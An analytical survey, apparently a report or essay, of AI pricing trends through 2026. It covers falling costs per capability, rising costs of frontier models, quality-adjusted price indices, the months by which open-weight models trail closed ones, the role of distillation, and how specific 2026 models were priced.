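Ord and Epoch AI disagree about whether the wait for a new capability to become affordable will be short, and whether it will grow with each new capability. Ord wrote that if hourly costs keep rising, people will have to wait for each new time horizon to become affordable. He doesn't deny that prices fall after launch, and Epoch AI doesn't deny that the first price can be high.

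The answer depends partly on what the AI replaces. In its reply, Epoch AI credits Ryan Greenblatt, of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, with the point that even the initial cost has to be compared with the cost of a person doing the same task. Suppose that one year's best agent does a two-hour task for $240, and the next year's does a 20-hour task for $2,400. The cost per task has risen tenfold, but so has the cost of hiring an engineer at $120 per hour, so the new agent is just as competitive as the old one. If the new agent instead costs $24,000, its cost has to fall tenfold to match the engineer's, which takes between 12 and 17 months at Epoch AI's rates.

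Ord's forecast of a growing delay therefore holds only if the cost at launch rises faster than the human cost. A rise in dollars per task isn't enough. His hourly figures are the right measure because they already account for task length, but they depend on the doubtful OpenAI prices.

Epoch AI and Ord also disagree about RL. Epoch AI thinks the figure of 10,000 rests on too little data, because OpenAI had removed the numbers from the charts' horizontal axes and Ord had to read the slopes off a few points. Better methods could also change the slope. Epoch AI cites an experiment in which one RL method had more than twice the slope of another on comparable benchmarks, though with far less compute than OpenAI uses. Doubling the slope halves the number of tenfold increases a developer needs, so under Ord's rule a developer would need 100 times more RL instead of 10,000 times more.

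Ord's exchange rate also can't hold for every task because, as Epoch AI points out, RL lets models do some things that they couldn't do before with any amount of extra thinking. But Epoch AI agrees with Ord that RL does this largely by making long outputs useful, and harder tasks often need more steps anyway. Cheaper RL could therefore keep improving models' capabilities, but the newest capabilities could still be expensive to use at first.

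### Both trends in the same data

*The Price of Progress*, by Gundlach and colleagues, uses the same benchmarks to measure how much the cost of matching earlier performance has fallen and how much the cost of reaching new levels has risen. The team collected archived copies of Artificial Analysis' price pages from April 2024 to November 2025 and took the lowest price listed for each model. It used Epoch AI's data for models' scores and token counts on three benchmarks: GPQA Diamond, a mock version of AIME, and SWE-bench Verified. It then multiplied tokens by prices to get the cost of running each benchmark once.

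If a model's price changed, the team counted it as a new observation. This produced 138 observations of 93 models for GPQA Diamond, but only 21 observations of 19 models for SWE-bench Verified. For each benchmark, the team then fitted the equation:

log(cost) = *β*<sub>0</sub> + *β*<sub>1</sub> × logit(score) + *β*<sub>2</sub> × *t* + *ε*

Here *t* is time in years and *ε* is the part of the cost the equation doesn't explain. The logit of a score *s* is log(*s* / (1 − *s*)), which stretches the scale near 0% and 100%. On this scale, going from 90% to 99% is a slightly larger increase than going from 50% to 90%. The important number is *β*<sub>2</sub>, the change in cost over time among models with equal scores. If it is −1.67, the cost of a given score falls by a factor of *e*<sup>1.67</sup>, or about 5.3, each year.

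The main results leave out any model that an earlier one had beaten on both cost and score.

| Benchmark | Yearly fall in cost | 90% confidence interval | Open-weight models only |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | 5.3-fold | 2.4 to 11.5 | 4.6-fold |
| AIME (mock) | 11.7-fold | 5.3 to 25.9 | 4.7-fold |
| SWE-bench Verified | 4.7-fold | 0.7 to 32.2 | Too few models |

Gundlach and colleagues summarise this as a fall of 5 to 10 times a year, much slower than in Epoch AI's 2025 study of token prices. The interval for SWE-bench Verified, the benchmark closest to paid work, includes values below 1, which would mean that prices rose, so the data don't establish a fall on that benchmark.

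The decline also varied widely by score band. The cost of a score in the highest band on GPQA Diamond fell about 31-fold a year, while the cost of one in the lowest band fell only 1.7-fold. This fits Emberson and Roodman's finding that new capabilities get cheaper fastest.

To find out how much of the decline came from better algorithms, the team used the open-weight figures, which shrinking profit margins affect less. Other research had found that the hardware cost of a fixed amount of computing falls by 30% a year, or a factor of 1.43. Removing this leaves:

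- GPQA Diamond: 4.6 / 1.43 ≈ 3.2
- AIME: 4.7 / 1.43 ≈ 3.3

Algorithms therefore made a given score about three times cheaper each year. The team counts distillation, better training data and mixture-of-experts designs as algorithms. On AIME, costs fell about 2.5 times as fast in the full sample as among open-weight models alone. Shrinking profit margins at closed developers may explain some of this difference.

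The estimate depends heavily on which models the team included. Among all open-weight models, including those that an earlier model had beaten, the cost of a given GPQA Diamond score fell only 1.2-fold a year, less than cheaper hardware alone would produce. Gundlach and colleagues suggest that developers often build models for other purposes, such as speed. The threefold figure describes progress at the frontier, and a buyer who picks an open model without comparing prices may not benefit from it.

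### How fast the record gets more expensive

The cost of running the record-holding model rose between 3-fold and 18-fold a year, depending on the benchmark. Gundlach and colleagues attribute this to larger models and longer reasoning, and they warn that access to the best performance could become concentrated among people and organisations with large budgets. The increase is consistent with Ord's argument, but its rate is uncertain because the sample has only seven record-setting models for GPQA Diamond and five for each of the other benchmarks.

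The team also estimated how much of the improvement in scores depended on higher spending. It fitted the models' scores against time, first without and then with the cost of running the benchmark. On GPQA Diamond, including cost reduced the estimated yearly gain among models on the price-performance frontier from 1.30 to 0.68 on the logit scale, so higher spending accompanied roughly half of the progress. The share was about a fifth for SWE-bench Verified and 15% for AIME.

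This result doesn't hold for the seven record-setting models, among which the yearly gain on GPQA Diamond was 1.00 whether or not the equation included cost. Seven models are too few to separate the effects of spending and time if both rise together, so spending may still have mattered at the top. But the paper doesn't prove that half of each new record came from longer reasoning.

Scores under a spending cap show more directly what a buyer on a budget gets. On GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions, the best score available below a fixed cost levelled off for a time while the unrestricted record kept rising. A cap made comparatively little difference on SWE-bench Verified and on AIME, a mathematics competition. On AIME, a budget of 10 cents bought about the same score as $1 had bought three months earlier, so for competition mathematics, at least, long reasoning delayed cheap access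 by a few months.

Open-weight models supplied much of this cheap performance. In the team's plot of cost against error rate on GPQA Diamond as of November 2025, they made up most of the low- and mid-cost parts of the price-performance frontier, while closed models made up most of the part with the lowest error rates. Among open models, those that use all their parameters for every token were the most efficient at the lowest costs, but they stopped improving at an error rate of around 40%. Mixture-of-experts models reached lower error rates, but they also tended to be newer, so their design may not be the only reason.

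### A price index for the whole market

Gundlach and colleagues, like Emberson and Roodman, follow the cheapest route to each score. Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, measures something closer to what statistical agencies want, which is the change in price across all the models on sale after adjusting for their quality. Zhu, at the University of Oxford, gathered 21,024 list prices covering 3,208 models from February 2024 to August 2026. He combined scores from 64 benchmarks into one capability estimate, *θ*, for each model that had enough data, and fitted:

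log(price) = *α* + *βθ* + *δ*<sub>t</sub> + *ε*

*δ*<sub>t</sub> is the price level in month *t* for models of equal capability. In the paper's November 2026 revision, this price per token falls by 40% a year between January 2025 and July 2026, with a 95% interval of 10% to 59%. The decline is only 7% if Zhu instead follows each model's own price over time, as agencies usually do for software, because sellers seldom cut the price of an existing model and instead release a better one at a similar price.

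A 40% fall makes a given capability 1.7 times cheaper each year, far less than 5 to 10 times. The two results are compatible because Zhu's index averages over the market, including many models that a careful buyer would avoid. His figure also depends on how he measures capability. When he removed six benchmarks that he suspected of contamination, the ranking of models barely changed, but his estimate of the price decline became smaller, because the index uses the distances between models as well as their order. His alternative methods give central estimates ranging from 29% to 59% a year. The index didn't fall in the last seven months of the period.

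For the question of long reasoning, the price per completed task matters more. Zhu multiplied each model's token price by the number of output tokens it uses per task and calculated the index in three ways:

| Method | Period | Yearly change in price per task | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| One fit to all months | April 2025 to July 2026 | +36% | −46% to +326% |
| Seven-month windows | September 2025 to July 2026 | +120% | −15% to +475% |
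| Thirteen-month windows | March to July 2026 | −38% | −77% to +86% |

Two estimates show a rise and one shows a fall, and all three intervals include zero. The methods also cover different periods. A window must fill with data before it produces a price change, so the thirteen-month window, which Zhu had chosen in advance, gives only four monthly changes. He reported in the first version of the paper that the price per task had stopped falling, but withdrew that result in November.

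The main problem is that Artificial Analysis measured token use only once per model, in July or August 2026, and Zhu had to apply those counts to every earlier month. If a model used 20,000 tokens per task at launch and an update halved this, the cost of the task would halve, but the index would use 10,000 tokens throughout and record no change. The data also include only 14 of the 87 models that Emberson and Roodman identified as the cheapest way to reach some score, so Zhu can't use the index to test their 13-fold decline. Zhu concludes that finding out whether completed work got cheaper will require monthly token counts.

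## 2026: how far open-weight models trail, and why

Open-weight models supply much of the cheap performance on the market, so a new capability often becomes cheap only once an open model has it. In 2026, estimates of how long open models take to catch up ranged from two to ten months. Open models trail further on some kinds of work than on others, but much of the spread comes from researchers defining "catching up" differently.

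### Two ways to time a lag

OpenAI released o1-preview on 12 September 2024, and DeepSeek-R1 reached a similar level 130 days later. In January 2025, the best open model was therefore where the closed frontier had been four months before. This gap is the backward-looking lag. The forward-looking question, in September, was how long o1-preview's lead would last. The answer was also 130 days, but nobody could know that until R1 came out.

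A government preparing for a dangerous capability needs to know the forward-looking lag, which is how long open-weight models will take to match a given closed model. This is unknown for the newest models. Averaging only the leads that have ended could underestimate it, because the leads still running may turn out to be the longest. Most estimates from 2026 are therefore backward-looking.

In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) used an Artificial Analysis index that puts models from different years on one scale. For each open model, he measured the time from the first day a publicly available closed model matched or beat its score to the day the open model's weights became public.

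| Open-weight model | Developer | Days behind at release |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | Meta | 71 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek | 130 |
| Kimi K3 | Moonshot | 95 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Moonshot | 64 |
| Ergo | Amazon | 175 |

An open model's lag is smallest on the day of its release. When Kimi K3.1 Pro came out on 4 November 2026, it matched Claude Fable 5.1, which was then 64 days old. By 3 December no open model had overtaken K3.1 Pro, so the lag had grown to 93 days. If K3.1 Pro stayed the best open model for 90 days, the average lag over that time would be about 109 days. The best American open model in December, Ergo, was about three months further behind, which matters to buyers who can't use Chinese models.

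The starting point can affect the measured lag even more. Llama 3.1 405B came out on 23 July 2024, 71 days after OpenAI released GPT-4o on 13 May. That lag measures how dated the best open model was in July 2024. But GPT-4 had been on sale since 14 March 2023, so a GPT-4-level capability stayed closed for 16 months. The frontier had moved little between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, which let Llama 3.1 405B make up more than a year of delay in one release.

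Under a more lenient rule, which treats models as equal if the difference between their scores isn't statistically significant, Epoch AI rated Llama 3.1 405B level with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then the best closed model. By the same rule, the open model DeepSeek-V2 had already caught up with GPT-4 after 14 months, scoring 125 to GPT-4's 126.

### Four months or six

In October 2025, Epoch AI estimated that open models had trailed by an average of 3.5 months since January 2023, with a 90% confidence interval of 1.1 to 5.3 months. The average gap on the Epoch Capabilities Index was 7 points.

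In May 2026, Epoch AI put the lag at four months and the gap at 8 points on its index, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Epoch had changed its method, so these figures don't show that open models had fallen further behind. For every day from 1 January to 28 May, it took the best open model and looked for the last date on which the closed frontier was not significantly better. It recalculated the index many times from resampled benchmark scores, and counted the open model as having plausibly caught up if it came out ahead in at least 5% of the recalculations.

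That rule favors open models. When Epoch required the open model's score to be strictly higher, the lag rose to six months. For example, Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 scored 151.6 on 20 April 2026, below the 153.5 that Google's Gemini 3 Pro had scored five months earlier. By the end of May, Gemini 3 Pro's score was more than six months old. A buyer who needs an open model at least as good as last year's closed one should plan on a six-month lag.

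Epoch AI found a longer lag when it compared countries, with Chinese models trailing American ones by an average of seven months between 2023 and the end of 2025, and a range of 4 to 14 months. This comparison covers many of the same models as the October estimate, because nearly all the leading Chinese models were open and the American frontier models were closed. But it counts two models as equal only if their scores are within one point, and it excludes Meta's open models, which led several Chinese ones in 2024.

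The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) got a result similar to Epoch's stricter one. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, was about as capable overall as GPT-5.2, released in December 2025. CAISI thought GLM-5.2 was probably the best open model at its release, so this also suggests a lag of six months.

### Longer lags on private tests

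Benchmark contamination is less likely when the questions are secret. A 2026 analysis of 17 benchmarks found that open models trailed by 4 to 6 months on the nine public ones and by 8 to 10 months on the eight private ones.

The analysis set thresholds on each benchmark, usually five percentage points apart, and measured the time between a closed model first crossing a threshold and an open model doing so, which gave about 110 measurements. Few benchmarks had results for every important model, so Claude Opus 4.7 judged whether the models in each pair were plausibly the first closed and first open models to cross, and the human authors overruled it in some cases. The result depends on those judgements, although the lag changed over time in much the same way on both groups of tests.

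CAISI's scores show the difference between public and private tests more directly. In its private test, PortBench, a model rewrites command-line programs in another programming language, and hidden checks then test the result.

| Test | Questions | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond (science) | Public | 91.4% | 90.9% | 95.5% |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repair) | Public | 75.3% | 87.1% | 81.0% |
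| PortBench (software rewriting) | Private | 41.7% | 60.7% | 78.0% |

GLM-5.2 trailed GPT-5.5 by six points on the public software test and by 36 on the private one. Z.ai had ranked GLM-5.2 between Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 on coding, but CAISI found it significantly weaker than the older Opus 4.6 on PortBench. Some of these differences may be due to how difficult the tests are. GPQA Diamond, for example, leaves little room above 91%, so it can't measure a large gap even if one exists.

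Private tests can also make open models look worse than they are. Some testers run open models through outside hosting companies to keep the questions secret, and those companies' software sometimes degrades a model's performance without anyone noticing. CAISI avoided this problem by running GLM-5.2 on its own servers, and it checked its setup by reproducing two of Z.ai's published scores. Its PortBench result is therefore good evidence that public scores understate the lag in software work, at least for this model. The lag in ordinary business use could plausibly be longer still, because the largest closed developers have more paying customers to learn from, but nobody has measured it.

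### Hacking and furniture

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests how well models can attack computer systems. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026) puts leading open-weight models 4 to 7 months behind the frontier. The lag was 6 to 10 months for the models AISI had tested from the first nine months of 2025.

The shorter figure comes from 70 separate tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program or breaking weak encryption. GLM-5.2 did about as well on these as Claude Opus 4.6, released four months earlier, at all four levels of difficulty. The longer figure comes from simulated networks that a model has to break into without help. One requires 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. There, GLM-5.2 got only as far as Claude Opus 4.5, released almost seven months before it. AISI gives this second comparison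 less weight because it has few such networks and can't tell whether a model stopped because it lacked hacking skill or because it lost track of a long task.

AISI also warns against assuming that open models will match the newest closed ones as quickly. GLM-5.2 had caught up with models from February, but in April the closed models Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made some of the largest jumps AISI had recorded. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports that in October GLM-5.3, the best open model on Epoch's index of hacking ability, was 6 to 7 months behind. Epoch's index is different from AISI's measure, so this doesn't establish that the lag grew after July.

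Outside hacking and software, Epoch tested models on photographs of half-built IKEA furniture. The best score rose from 28% to 80% in ten months, and open models were about seven months behind.

### Is the lag shrinking?

In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, written for the research firm SemiAnalysis, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) argue that open models catch up twice as fast in each new era of AI. They divide the history of language models into three eras, each with its own benchmarks, and measure how long open models took to match the first important closed model of each. In the first era, Llama 3.1 405B was the first open model to pass GPT-3.5 Turbo. In the second, the reasoning era, an updated DeepSeek-R1 matched o1-preview after 8.5 months, about half as long as catching up took in the first. In the third, the era of agents, Kimi K2.6 passed Claude Opus 4.5 after 4.8 months.

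The 17-benchmark analysis found nearly the opposite, that the lag was smallest around R1's release in January 2025 and had grown since.

The two results measure different things. Cloutier and colleagues time how long the first model of an era keeps its lead, and ignore how far the frontier moves during that time. So open models could match each era's first model sooner while newer closed models pulled further ahead. The two analyses also disagree about whether the original R1 caught up with o1-preview. Raschka and the 17-benchmark analysis count it as having done so after about four months, but on Cloutier and colleagues' benchmarks it fell 12 points short, and only the May 2025 version closed the gap.

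The halving trend is based on three eras, and the lag in the last era depends on which model it is measured from. Cloutier and colleagues measure from Opus 4.5 because they consider it the first reliable agent, although GPT-5.2 outscored it on the same benchmarks. Open models took six months to pass GPT-5.2, so measuring from that model gives a fall from 8.5 months to 6, well short of a halving. Cloutier and colleagues also say that Kimi K3 outscores Claude Fable 5 on their benchmarks, but that they still prefer Fable for their daily work.

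The lag between release dates also leaves out the time that developers of closed models hold them back before release. OpenAI held GPT-4 for 218 days after it finished training the model. Cloutier and colleagues estimate that Anthropic held back its Mythos model for about 114 days before releasing a version to the public as Fable. If an open model appears 64 days after a closed model that was held back for 114 days, it comes 178 days after the closed model's developer first had the capability. The open model's developer may have held it back too, though probably not for as long.

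### A tenfold gap in compute

A lag of about six months is surprisingly short given how much less the followers spend. In 2025, Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute as MiniMax and Z.ai, two Chinese developers of open models, combined, and OpenAI spent even more. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), a newsletter by Anson Ho, examines how poorer laboratories could make up a tenfold difference by inventing better methods, copying the leaders' methods, or training on the leaders' models. For each approach, Ho asks whether it helps the poorer laboratory more than the richer one, because a method that makes everyone's training three times as efficient leaves the leader's tenfold advantage unchanged.

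Ho concludes that rich laboratories probably have the advantage in invention. Testing whether a method works at large scale takes a lot of compute, and some methods save more compute in larger training runs. The leaders can also pay more for talent. Junior researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earn about twice as much as those at DeepSeek, after adjusting for the cost of living. Scaling laws and reasoning models came from companies with plenty of compute. Scarcity might still make a laboratory more inventive. DeepSeek developed several techniques that save compute, and a company with small training runs loses less when a risky idea fails.

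Copying a system is faster than developing the original. After DeepMind announced AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins, a small academic team built a similar system within seven months from only a rough description. Their system scored about 80% on a standard test, against 90% for AlphaFold 2, and may have used half the compute. Several developers also released reasoning models within months of o1.

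Even so, a laboratory that understood a new method on the day of release would need perhaps three months to train a model with it, and the leader would keep improving during that time. MiniMax and Z.ai also spend much more on experiments than on their final training runs, which would be unnecessary if they could learn everything by copying. The leaders can also copy their followers, especially from open models. Ho doubts that copying makes up for a tenfold gap.

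### What distillation can transfer

Distillation is the most promising of the three for a poorer laboratory, because it lets the laboratory train on outputs from a model that a rival paid to develop. DeepSeek demonstrated the method by training several sizes of Qwen2.5, an open model from Alibaba, on about 800,000 examples from its own model R1. At roughly 5,000 tokens each, the examples total about 4 billion tokens, or about 0.03% of the 14.8 trillion DeepSeek used to train V3.

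| Model | Active parameters | AIME (mathematics) | MATH (mathematics) | GPQA (science) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

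The smallest model distilled from R1 uses about a twenty-fifth as many parameters per token. It gets 86% of R1's score on MATH but less than half of its score on GPQA, where guessing gets about 25%. Epoch AI estimates that distillation reduced the pretraining compute needed for a given GPQA score by a factor of several, and for a given MATH score by a factor of hundreds or more. A company that wanted only a mathematics tutor could therefore save far more compute than one that wanted a general-purpose model.

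Ho has only patchy evidence about distillation's effect on broad ability. The open model Olmo 3 beat the best open models of its size with a sixth of the training tokens, but its developers also used other methods, so distillation reduced the tokens needed by at most a factor of six. OpenAI's small models may be another example. People preferred GPT-5 to GPT-5-mini only about 56% of the time, though the mini versions do much worse on some tests, particularly those that require a lot of factual knowledge.

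Laboratories can collect this data from a competitor's paid service. Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of training on Claude's answers. MiniMax allegedly had at least 10 million exchanges with Claude. At 10,000 tokens each, these would come to 100 billion tokens, 25 times what DeepSeek used for its Qwen models.

A leading company can limit distillation by refusing to sell its best model or restricting who can use it. A model also can't learn from answers alone everything it would learn from its own trial and error, so a follower still has to pay for reinforcement learning. Ho's "weak guess" is that distillation shrinks a tenfold gap severalfold but doesn't close it.

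### Did Kimi K3 depend on distillation?

Three months later, Moonshot announced Kimi K3, which came closer to the frontier than any open model since R1. Nathan Lambert, who used to build the Olmo models, wrote in his newsletter Interconnects that K3 had cut the lag from a disputed 6 to 9 months to perhaps 3 to 5, close to the 95 days Raschka later measured. He credited Moonshot's skill in data, algorithms and training, and said Chinese laboratories had more chips free for training because they had fewer customers to serve. He thought distillation from American models had contributed little to K3.

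Lambert's evidence is indirect. He had K3's results, Moonshot's description of the design and his impressions from meeting the team, but no record of the training data. A high score doesn't rule out distillation, since he points out that a student model can outperform its teacher.

Moonshot says that K3 scales about 2.5 times as efficiently as Kimi K2, released a year earlier, thanks to a new architecture and better training and data. Even if that figure is right, a laboratory improving at that rate with a fixed amount of compute would need two and a half years to make up a tenfold gap. K3 must also have benefited from something else, such as much more compute, more reinforcement learning or distillation.

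Lambert also thinks that catching up costs less than leading, because the leader pays for the failed experiments and the follower already knows which capability is possible and roughly how to get it. This would let followers stay close without distillation, but it would help them less if they tried to overtake the leader.

### How long a tenfold gap should last

Suppose a leader trains a model with some new capability, and a follower has a tenth as much compute. If the compute needed for that capability falls by a factor of *k* each year, the follower can train it after:

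wait in months = 12 × log(10) / log(*k*)

Epoch's review of 2025 used a threefold yearly fall in the cost of training a model to a fixed level of capability. The cost could fall much faster for followers, who can learn from the leaders' methods and models, so the table also includes yearly falls of 6, 16 and 60 times. The second column of results is for a follower that doubles its compute every year, and the third is for one that has cut the tenfold gap to about 3.3 times through distillation.

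| Yearly fall in compute needed | Fixed compute | Compute doubles yearly | Fixed compute, with distillation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 25 months | 15 months | 13 months |
| 6-fold | 15 months | 11 months | 8 months |
| 16-fold | 10 months | 8 months | 5 months |
| 60-fold | 7 months | 6 months | 4 months |

If the compute needed falls threefold a year, the follower waits more than a year in every column, much longer than any of the average lags in 2026. The lags of 8 to 10 months on private benchmarks fit a fall of about 16-fold a year without distillation, or 6-fold with it. Epoch's stricter estimate of six months requires a fall of about 50-fold a year if the follower doubles its compute every year, or about 11-fold if its compute is fixed and distillation helps. With fixed compute and no distillation, a six-month lag requires a 100-fold fall each year, and a four-month lag requires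 a 1,000-fold fall.

Those last two figures do not measure the speed of algorithmic progress. The tenfold gap is in the companies' total spending, and the gap in spending on their final training runs can be smaller. The measured lag is shorter if followers train for public benchmarks. Other delays lengthen the lag, since a follower that can afford a training run still needs time to carry it out.

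Epoch's estimates of training compute show how unreliable a rate calculated from one pair of models can be. Alibaba's Qwen2-72B nearly matched GPT-4's index score in June 2024 with a seventh of the compute, which implies that the compute needed for a given score fell about fivefold a year. Kimi K2.5 came within two points of GPT-5 in under six months with an eleventh of the compute, a pace of more than 100-fold a year. A Qwen3 reasoning model came within two points of xAI's Grok 4 with about a hundredth of the compute, 16 days after Grok 4's release.

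Alibaba can't have made a hundredfold advance in 16 days. Much more likely, xAI used far more compute than it needed for that score. When a follower matches a leader that used more compute than necessary, the calculation counts the excess as the follower's progress. The estimates for both Grok 4 and GPT-5 are also speculative. The true catch-up rate is probably well above 3, but we can't determine it from these lags.

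### Will the lag last?

Ho expected the compute gap between American and Chinese developers to stay about the same or widen over the next two or three years. American companies were building data centres that cost tens of billions of dollars each, while export controls limited China's supply of chips. Z.ai's chief executive, Tang Jie, had said the gap in AI between the two countries might be widening. The leaders could also pull away by using their best models to speed up their own research. The gap could narrow if Chinese companies rented or smuggled more chips, or if China's own chip industry eventually caught up.

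The lag also depends on which developers choose to release their weights. For years, Alibaba released smaller models but kept its largest ones closed, and in 2026 Meta released its flagship Muse Spark without weights. If Moonshot had also withheld K3's weights, open models would have appeared to fall further behind, even though what developers could build had not changed. In July, however, China's president, Xi Jinping, publicly backed open AI, and Alibaba announced that it would release the weights of a 2.4-trillion-parameter model.

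*The End of the Foundation Model Era* (Grogan, 2026) argues that each extra dollar spent on training buys less advantage over open models, so expensive pretraining no longer protects a company from competition. Part of Grogan's evidence is that scores rose less from GPT-3 to GPT-4 than in the previous generation. He gives an increase on MMLU from about 70% to 86.4%, but Hoffmann and colleagues cite 43.9% for GPT-3, which makes the increase more than 40 points. He also treats the reported $6 million for DeepSeek's training as the cost of matching the frontier, although it covers only the training run.

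The evidence better fits a weaker version of Grogan's claim, in which companies that keep spending stay ahead but each dollar buys less of a lead. Open models trailed by an average of 7 index points between 2023 and late 2025, and by 8 points in early 2026. If the leaders' training costs kept growing 2.4-fold a year, the rate Cottier and colleagues found for the years up to 2023, the same lead would have cost about 14 times as much after three years.

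Lambert expects open models to matter even if they never take the lead. He describes their spread through the economy as a "much slower starting, but potentially bigger exponential". It starts slowly because businesses adapt open models to their own work, which takes far longer than subscribing to a finished product. Strong open models also limit what the leading companies can charge, and so how much they can invest in the next generation. But Lambert adds that if closed models get too far ahead in raw capability, the freedom to customise a weaker open model may not be worth much. A firm sorting invoices could accept a model that is six months or even two years old, but a firm looking for flaws in its software before attackers find them might not be able to wait six weeks for a better model.

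## 2026: which models give the most capability at each price

In June 2026, a buyer who wanted to avoid flagship prices would often have done best with an open-weight model, though it trailed the leaders by some months. By the end of October, closed models offered better value at almost every budget. On 17 November, OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Sol, a mid-priced closed model. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reports that Sol scored about the same as GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship from eleven weeks earlier, at about 15% of the cost per task.

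### Why scores from different months don't match

Artificial Analysis (2026) calculates a model's cost per task by dividing the total cost of running its index by the number of tasks, including failed ones.

The company's revisions of the index changed models' costs per task as well as their scores, so only figures from the same version are comparable. Claude Fable 5 scored 64.9 when Anthropic released it on 9 June and 60 a week later. GPT-6 Astra scored 53 in September, at $3.26 per task. In November it scored 57, at $6.24 per task, although its token prices were the same. OpenAI had already replaced the model by then.

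### Spring: new models cost more than the ones they replaced

Early in 2026, the top-ranked model was one of the cheaper ones. DeepLearning.AI's *Gemini Takes the Lead* reports that Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro led the index and cost $892 to test, compared with $2,486 for Claude Opus 4.6 and $2,304 for GPT-5.2. The open-weight GLM-5 cost $547 to test and scored three points below Claude Opus 4.6.

Prices then rose, and dsebastien's blog post *AI API prices are rising* lists the main increases. GPT-5.5 cost about twice as much per token as GPT-5.4, which OpenAI had released six weeks earlier. Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash cost five times as much as Gemini 2.5 Flash for input tokens and about 3.6 times as much for output tokens.

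DeepLearning.AI's *Gemini 3.5 Flash Pairs Smarts With Speed* reports that Artificial Analysis paid $1,552 to run its tests on Gemini 3.5 Flash at high reasoning effort, 74% more than on Gemini 3.1 Pro, Google's best model. Flash cost more because it wrote so many tokens before answering. Google had used the name "Flash" for its fast, cheap models, so buyers who relied on the name could have chosen the more expensive model by mistake.

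Willison thought that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were "probing the price tolerance of their API customers". Dsebastien suggested they could do so because better models need more computing, which the companies had stopped subsidising, and because customers who have built their software around a model find it hard to switch. Neither writer had access to the companies' costs, so it's unclear how much of each price increase was markup.

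Claude Fable 5 continued the pattern in June, at $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens, twice the price of Claude Opus 4.8. At launch it was almost five points ahead of any other company's best model. Artificial Analysis (2026) suspected that it was larger than Anthropic's earlier public models. Larger open-weight models tend to recall more facts correctly, and Fable 5 had the highest accuracy Artificial Analysis had measured on its test of factual knowledge. If Fable 5 is larger, some of its higher price reflected a higher cost of running it.

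The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 dominates new industry benchmarks at a steep premium* reports that Fable 5 cost $3.48 per task on a benchmark for strategy and operations work, while the open-weight DeepSeek V4 Pro cost 3 cents and scored 12 points lower. Each extra point from Fable 5 cost about 29 cents per task, almost ten times the price of a DeepSeek answer. GLM-5.2, the best open-weight model on these tests, cost between 26 and 58 cents.

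In June, the market seemed to consist of expensive closed models at the top and cheap open ones below. Dsebastien described a split in which prices for closed models rose while open releases kept reducing the lowest prices.

### July: Kimi K3 and its closed competitors

When Moonshot announced Kimi K3, OpenAI had already started to fill the gap with its GPT-5.6 family, which came in three sizes called Sol, Terra and Luna. According to The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 Sol nearly matches Fable 5 on aggregated benchmarks*, Sol scored 59 on the Artificial Analysis index, one point behind Fable 5, and cost $1.04 per task, about a third as much as Fable. Terra cost half as much as Sol and scored 55, the same as GPT-5.5. GPT-5.5 had cost $0.99 per task in June, so OpenAI's customers could get the same score for about half the money by switching to Terra.

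Moonshot announced K3 on 16 July and promised to publish the weights on 27 July. K3 scored 57 on the Artificial Analysis index, behind only Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. Interconnects reported that it ranked second on the Vals AI index, another combined ranking, and first on a leaderboard for designing web pages and other interfaces.

K3 cost $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens. This was 60% of the price of Opus 4.8, which scored one point lower, but it was high for an open-weight model. K3's input tokens cost 21 times as much as DeepSeek-V4-Flash's, and its output tokens cost 56 times as much.

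One reason is its size. K3 is a mixture-of-experts model with 2.8 trillion parameters. It activates only 16 of its 896 experts for each token, but a host still has to hold the whole model in memory. If K3 were compressed as much as DeepSeek-V4-Flash, it would need about 1.5 terabytes. Big Technology's *AI Model Prices Are Falling At The Worst Moment* also notes that K3's size makes it expensive to run. Moonshot itself struggled to meet demand and paused new subscriptions, though developers could still pay for the model by the token. Few hosting companies can serve a model this large efficiently, which probably limits how far competition can lower its price.

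Meta and xAI released closed models cheaper than Opus 4.8 within about a week of K3's release. Big Technology describes Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 as competitive with Opus 4.8 on some benchmarks at a fraction of the price. xAI's Grok 4.5 was competitive on coding at less than half of Opus 4.8's price, or below $2.50 for input and $12.50 for output. Grok 4.5 was also cheaper per token than K3, which is an open model.

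Many commentators treated K3 as part of a wave of cheap Chinese models. Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* wrote that American flagship models could become expensive niche products, since most office work doesn't need the smartest model. It quoted the technology chief of Firefox maker Mozilla, who said models costing up to 50 times less were good enough for many routine tasks. That argument is reasonable, but it applies better to DeepSeek-V4-Flash than to K3. Big Technology expected that six or more developers might eventually compete at the frontier instead of two or three, which would reduce profit margins whether or not the new competitors published their weights.

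Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 displaced Fable 5 on 24 July, eight days after K3's announcement, with a one-point lead. Artificial Analysis' *Opus 5* (2026) considers it effectively tied with Fable 5, at a 26% lower cost per task.

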